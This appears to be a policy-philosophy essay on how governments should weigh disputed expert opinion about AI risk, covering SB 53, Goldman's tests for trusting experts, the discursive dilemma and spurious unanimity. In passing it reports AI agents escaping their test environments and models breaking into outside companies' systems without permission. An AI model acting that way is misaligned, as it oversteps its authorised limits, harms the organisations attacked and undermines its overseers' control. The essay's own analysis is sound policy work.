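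SB 53 has a similar gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what will happen after a report is made. Later, after AI agents had escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that mandatory reporting needs to come with the power to investigate serious incidents. Someone who supported SB 53 only as a transparency measure might oppose that power.

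Sunstein could reply that arguments about particular cases are easier to settle than arguments about the future of humanity. An official deciding whether a company should have reported a break-in doesn't need to know the probability of extinction. After enough such decisions, companies will also have a fair idea of what the law requires. But courts developed labour law over thousands of disputes, whereas a regulator may have to make its first decision about a dangerous AI system very quickly.

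*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) suggests that people are likely to disagree less about decision procedures than about the decisions themselves. Priya, Tom and Lena could accept an independent board without knowing how it would rule, as long as each expected a fair hearing. But they would probably care a great deal about who appointed its members.

Careful drafting also helps. A duty to report "loss of control" is likely to cause arguments about what a model was trying to do, which even its developer may find hard to answer, as Anthropic's changing account of the summer's attacks showed. A duty to report whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission would have covered those attacks whatever the explanation. Drafting the duty this way follows Stix and Maas's advice to agree on concrete policies and reduces the problem with evidence that worried Rawls.

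### When agreement produces weak policy

If every group can veto whatever it dislikes, only the mildest measures will survive. The history of SB 53 partly supports this. A July 2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law dropped that requirement. But the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk became stricter during the same negotiations, falling from 100 deaths to 50.

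Groups that disagree can also trade to get more than the minimum they all accept. The California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues, and Encode and Secure AI Project, which work on AI safety. Besides its safety rules, the law set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. People who cared little about catastrophe could therefore support the bill to get cheaper access to computing power. Similarly, a sceptic might accept a duty to report near misses if Lena agreed that reports would never lead to fines.

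Weak laws can be worthwhile if they produce information that helps people decide whether to go further. SB 53's reports could do this, but only if they cover more than major harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists explicit coverage of near misses and precursors of major risks among its criteria for national reporting systems. A law that requires reports only of deaths and billion-dollar losses might produce none for years, and sceptics could then cite their absence as evidence that AI is safe.

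Whether to settle for a weak law depends on what would happen otherwise. If the alternative is no law, even Lena should usually accept the weak one. If a stronger law might pass next year, passing a weak one now could delay it by making legislators think they have dealt with the problem. Lena has the most to lose from that delay because she thinks the first serious loss of control could be irreversible, while Priya can expect more chances to improve the law after each failure.

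## Does agreement on narrower claims justify deferring to experts on policy?

When AI researchers agree about how today's systems behave, outsiders usually have good reason to believe them. Their agreement about the distant future deserves less trust, and it can't settle policy, which also depends on costs and values that AI researchers don't specialise in. Each premise of an argument can also have majority support among experts while most of them reject its conclusion, and experts can all support a law for reasons that contradict one another.

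### How an outsider can judge experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Outsiders can sometimes check an argument. If investigators publish what a model wrote while it broke into a company's systems, a careful reader can see whether it ignored signs that the company was real. More often the premises are too technical to check, and outsiders can only judge how well each side answers the other's objections. Goldman accepts this as weak evidence, though a practised debater may seem better informed than they are. Such evidence helps little with AI catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side could list the other's best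 arguments after eight weeks, but neither was convinced.

Credentials are evidence of expertise only in the subject they cover. Everyone who answered the AI Impacts survey had published research on AI, which is good evidence that they understand machine learning. But only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Publishing AI research is even weaker evidence that someone understands liability law, or what would be lost by pausing development.

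Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People at AI companies can profit from fast releases, while safety researchers may find it easier to raise money when the public is worried. A whole field can also share a bias, in which case asking more of its experts doesn't help. Admissions against interest are more credible. Anthropic had little commercial reason to disclose that its models had attacked outside organisations, but a strong one to conclude that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

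Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Outsiders can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something that other people don't.

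Judged by track record, AI researchers do best on claims about present systems, because events often confirm or refute those claims within months. Forecasts of AI progress take a few years to check, and so far experts have mostly underestimated it. Nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction. A good record on other questions might be some evidence, but an outsider would need some expertise to judge how similar those questions are to predicting extinction.

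Few AI researchers have a track record of predicting the effects of laws, which is the record that matters for policy. Policy decisions also require value judgments. Suppose a law would delay new medicines by two years and reduce the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. Someone who knew both figures exactly would still have to decide whether the trade was worthwhile, and no track record could show that they had decided correctly.

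Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, experts know many of the true answers in their field and can work out new ones. In the weak sense, they only have to know the evidence and how prominent researchers interpret it. Both sides of the dispute over AI catastrophe include many weak experts. Some of them may be strong experts too, but outsiders have no good way to tell which.

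### When many experts count as one

Ten experts who agree are more convincing than one only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. When an outsider learns that an expert accepts a claim, they should multiply the odds they give the claim by

P(expert accepts it, if it is true) / P(expert accepts it, if it is false)

Suppose an expert would accept a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Acceptance is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so an outsider who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67%, on learning that the expert accepts it. If five such experts accepted it independently, the odds would rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. But if the other four believe whatever the first one does, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

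The same is true if the others copy the first expert only some of the time, as long as they are no more likely to copy when the claim is true. Their agreement adds evidence only if they might have noticed a mistake, either by gathering their own evidence or by critically examining the first expert's reasoning before accepting it.

Claims about present systems rest on fairly independent evidence. AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR have each run their own tests and found models that misbehave. Estimates of extinction risk are much less independent, because researchers can't run separate experiments on it and many of them have read the same few arguments. AI Impacts' median estimate of 5% comes from thousands of people, but it is far less informative than thousands of separate measurements would be. Sceptics have the same problem, since many of them rely on the same comparisons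 with earlier technologies.

Lohn gives an example of how much it can matter whether experts' evidence is independent. Two experts have beliefs in catastrophe, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, of 4.5% and 6%, and each assigns 70% to ignorance. If they have separate evidence, their combined belief is about 7.8%, higher than either expert's own. If they have read the same articles and judged them differently, a suitable combined figure is 5.2%.

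So a minority can sometimes be more credible than a majority. Goldman argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them, because he thinks creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions. If a survey finds AI researchers split 60 to 40, an outsider who knows nothing about how they formed their views has little reason to side with the majority.

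### Why agreed premises may not give an agreed conclusion

Suppose outsiders do have good reason to trust the majority on each narrow claim. They still can't assume that the majority accepts what follows from those claims. Take three experts:

| | Developers will build AI that outperforms people within decades | Alignment will still be unsolved then | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
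| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. A journalist could truthfully report that most experts expect AI to outperform people within decades and that most expect alignment to be unsolved by then. Readers would naturally conclude that most experts expect people to build such AI before they can align it, but only expert A does.

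List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. List and Pettit proved that it extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure gives every member equal influence, decides every question by the same rule, and works for any combination of consistent individual views, it cannot guarantee that the group will take a position on every question, never contradict itself, and accept whatever follows from its positions.

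One of their examples closely resembles a decision about AI policy. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so two out of three accept each claim, but all three oppose buying the device. The same could happen with a licensing system for AI. Most experts could think that AI is dangerous, most that licensing would reduce the danger, and most that the cost is bearable, while none of them supports licensing.

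A group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows, but then it may adopt a policy that every member opposes. It can also avoid contradiction on k connected questions by endorsing only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. For the three questions in the table, that means more than two-thirds. None of the majorities there is that large, so the group would endorse nothing. A panel with ten connected questions would need more than 90% support for each statement, so it might endorse very few.

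List and Pettit also describe a case in which ordinary majority voting gives consistent answers. Suppose an odd number of experts could stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. The majority's answers would then match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. AI experts might line up this way if they differed only in how worried they were. But some expect powerful AI soon and think it will be easy to control, while others expect it later and think it will be hard to control, and no single line fits both disagreements.

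A similar puzzle can arise for one person, and Douven and Romeijn's *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* connects the two. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you can be 99.9% sure that any given ticket will lose, but you know that one will win. Being confident of each claim on a list doesn't mean you should be confident that they are all true.

We can work out how far apart the two can be. Suppose 80% of experts accept each of three claims. Then 20% reject each one, so at most 60% reject at least one of them, and at least 40% accept all three. No more than 80% can accept all three. In general, if the shares are a, b and c, the share that accepts all three is

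at least a + b + c − 2 (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smallest of a, b and c

If 80% of experts accept each of three claims, the share who accept all three can be as low as 40%, if different people reject each claim, or as high as 80%, if the same people reject every claim. With five such claims, the share can be anywhere from zero to 80%. The same limits apply to the probability that all the claims are true, for one expert who gives each claim a probability of 80%.

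An expert can avoid this uncertainty by giving each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, as Joe Carlsmith did in his argument about power-seeking AI. Anyone can then multiply the numbers to get the probability that all the claims are true. An even simpler option is for survey organisers to ask about the conclusion as well as the premises.

### When agreement on an action carries weight

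A government could ask experts which policies they support instead of working from premises. Their agreement is quite informative if they share values and differ only about probabilities.

Let v(s) be how much better policy X is than no policy in scenario s, and suppose all the experts accept these values. Expert i gives scenario s the probability pᵢ(s). If every expert prefers X, then

Σₛ pᵢ(s) v(s) > 0 for every expert i

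Now give each expert a weight wᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. On the weighted average of their probabilities, the expected value of X is

Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s)] v(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ pᵢ(s) v(s)] > 0

So X is better than no policy whatever the weights are, and the government doesn't have to decide which expert is the best forecaster. For example, an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and one who puts it at 0.38% would both support the $10 billion research programme described earlier if they shared the values in that example. So would anyone who averaged the two figures. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the two experts would disagree, and the government would have to decide how much to trust each of them.

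Averaging experts' estimates can give a badly wrong answer when the experts have private evidence. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) demonstrates this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* with two people who draw balls from an urn, but it could also happen with AI. Suppose a model will cause a disaster only if both of its safeguards have failed, and each has an independent 5% chance of failure. One engineer checks only the first safeguard and finds that it has failed. She puts the chance of disaster at 5%, the chance that the second has failed too. Another engineer checks only the second safeguard, finds that it has failed, and also estimates 5%. The average of their estimates is 5%, even though both safeguards have failed.

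If two engineers each put the risk of disaster at 5%, any average of their answers is also 5%. But an engineer who had found a working safeguard would have said zero, so a minister who hears "5%" from both can work out that both safeguards have failed and that disaster is certain. If a safe release is worth +1 and a disaster −10, each engineer expects a release to be worth +0.45 and recommends it, even though it would actually be worth −10.

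The engineers would realise this as soon as they compared figures. Governments should therefore ask experts what they have seen as well as what they recommend, especially when the experts work at rival AI companies that keep their test results secret.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Experts' support for a policy can also mislead when their values differ. In another of Mongin's examples, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and would be glad to see it go. The other group loves the old way of life and wants the bridge because it expects only a little more convenience. Their disagreement about what the bridge will do offsets their disagreement about what they want it to do, so both groups support it.

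Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". He argues that an international organisation willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat the country's unanimous support as a reason to build it. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives a shorter example in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Something similar could happen with a proposal to merge a country's leading AI companies into one national project. Suppose everyone accepts that the project would stop short of superintelligence if the danger of losing control turned out to be real, and would build it otherwise. Hana thinks the danger is probably real and wants AI development to stop. She is horrified by the idea of a government owning a superintelligence. Omar thinks the danger is probably imaginary. He wants his country to have superintelligence first and thinks a halt would waste its lead.

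| | Hana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real | 90% | 10% |
| Value of the project if the danger is real | +1 | −3 |
| Value of the project if it is not | −3 | +1 |
| Expected value on their own probability | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Expected value if the chance is 50% | −1 | −1 |

Hana's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, and Omar's mirror-image calculation gives the same result, so both support the project. If they both adopted the average of their two probabilities of danger, both would oppose it. Hana supports the project only if that probability is above 75%, and Omar only if it is below 25%, so if new evidence brings them to the same view of the danger, at least one of them will stop supporting it.

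It would be a mistake to tell the public that the project must be wise because experts on both sides support it. But Mongin doesn't claim that a policy with this kind of support must be bad. An outsider might decide that Hana is right about everything and build the project for her reasons. Mongin also doesn't think such cases discredit democracy, since people can legitimately elect a president for conflicting reasons. So a parliament could approve the project with votes from both camps, much as Sunstein's judges agree on a ruling without agreeing on a theory.

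A simple way to detect spurious unanimity is to ask each expert whether they would still support the policy if those who disagree with them about the danger were right. Hana and Omar would both say no, while most supporters of incident reporting in the previous section would say yes.

### Leaving policy to voters

One response is to defer to experts on the narrower claims and let the public and its representatives decide what to do about them. The International AI Safety Report, which makes no specific policy recommendations, follows roughly this division. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want ordinary politics to decide. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes them as saying that better policymaking is important "for the democratic process to work more generally". They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI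 as Normal Technology* that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The best reply is that experts' findings already contain value judgements. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) argues that economists build values into their basic concepts, and mentions Pareto efficiency as the textbook example. A situation is Pareto efficient if nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less. That can be true of a society in which one person owns nearly everything, so an economist who recommends efficiency has already judged how much inequality matters.

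AI experts make choices like this when they define "catastrophe". One study of AI risk included a collapse of privacy, while others counted only deaths. A voter who defers to experts on "the chance of catastrophe" also accepts their view of which harms are bad enough to include. But this is mainly a reason for experts to state their definitions and give separate figures for different harms, and it doesn't show that they should also choose the policy.

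### Taking precautions against a disputed risk

Others think a serious risk can justify strong action even while experts dispute the risk. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, has argued that regulation should not wait for more evidence. Lohn thinks experts' ignorance may justify more aggressive policies, because it leaves a catastrophe plausible.

It isn't always clear which policy is the cautious one, however. Suppose a government has to choose one of three policies, with these invented values:

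| | If AI stays easy to control | If AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful AI to a few licensed companies | −3 | +10 |
| Promote competition and open models | +3 | −10 |
| Require transparency and fund defences | +1 | +1 |

A government that wants the best worst case would choose transparency and defences, which are worth at least +1 whatever happens. If it instead wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret, the difference between what it gets and the best it could have had, it would choose licensing. Licensing is never more than 6 points short of the best choice, while transparency and defences fall 9 points short of licensing if AI becomes hard to control. Both rules are reasonable ways to be cautious, but they lead to different policies.

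Kapoor and Narayanan object to drastic precautions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they reply to a writer who favours limits on what AI companies can release. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, summarises three of their complaints: such measures tend to restrict people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of government. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, based on an interview with Krueger, adds that enforcement would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private companies.

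This last objection is the hardest to answer, because a government that abuses its control of AI is also a serious and disputed risk. If disputed risks justify precautions, they justify precautions against that abuse too. A supporter of licensing can reply that a country can repeal a bad law but can't reverse an extinction. That reply is strong if the law would be easy to repeal, but much weaker if the law leaves a few companies and officials with powerful AI and a reason to keep everyone else from having it.

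### Choosing measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two camps' policies can undermine each other. Licensing might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which they consider a greater danger if AI is a normal technology. Open models would spread power but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would start with "no regret" policies that help whichever camp is right, such as early warning systems and incident reporting, rather than seek a compromise. Winter and Bullock likewise recommend measures that suit a broad range of scenarios.

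Such measures avoid the problem with Hana and Omar's project, because each expert would still support them after adopting the other's view of the danger. In the table of three policies, only transparency and defences have a positive value in both columns.

The main objection is that measures acceptable to everyone may do too little. If p is the chance that AI becomes hard to control, the expected value of licensing is 13p − 3, that of promoting open models is 3 − 13p, and that of transparency and defences is always 1. Transparency and defences are the best choice only if p is between about 15% and 31%. At 50%, licensing is worth 3.5, so a government that refuses to go beyond transparency and defences gives up 2.5 points. In reality, governments can combine policies, but they may still have to decide whether to restrict open models as well.

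The choice also depends on which camps are included. Someone who thinks that any reporting rule will crush small companies would give transparency a negative value in the first column, and then no policy would help in both columns. Winter and Bullock also make assumptions in arguing for their approach, including that governments will inevitably have to oversee transformative AI to some degree.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't limit themselves to "no regret" policies either. They also recommend that governments promote competition, including through open models, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say governments should proceed cautiously and get better at changing course. But the release of an open model can't be undone, so their support for open models is a bet that their own view of AI is right.

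### Giving the forecasts no weight

Narayanan and Kapoor would also leave probabilities of AI catastrophe out of policy decisions because they consider the estimates unreliable. They add that nobody can reliably measure what society loses when a policy restricts AI either, and that a policy meant to prevent catastrophe might make one more likely.

The best reply comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who points out that every policy rests on some guess about the future. A government that ignores the forecasts and promotes open models still has to hope that AI will be easy to control. For a government that accepts the values in the table, that choice makes sense only if p is below about 15%. It would be better for officials to say they think p is that low, so that others can ask why.

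Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that "no regret" policies don't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. That is true of the policies with a positive value in both columns of the table, but to set policy on open models, Narayanan and Kapoor need at least a rough judgement about the danger.

Grace doesn't want governments to rely on exact figures either. She thinks urgent, more dedicated study would often be a better response than acting on the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund more research, including joint studies by people with opposing views and investigations of how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. So the two sides could support much of the same research, though they disagree about whether a government should take a median of 5% into account in the meantime.
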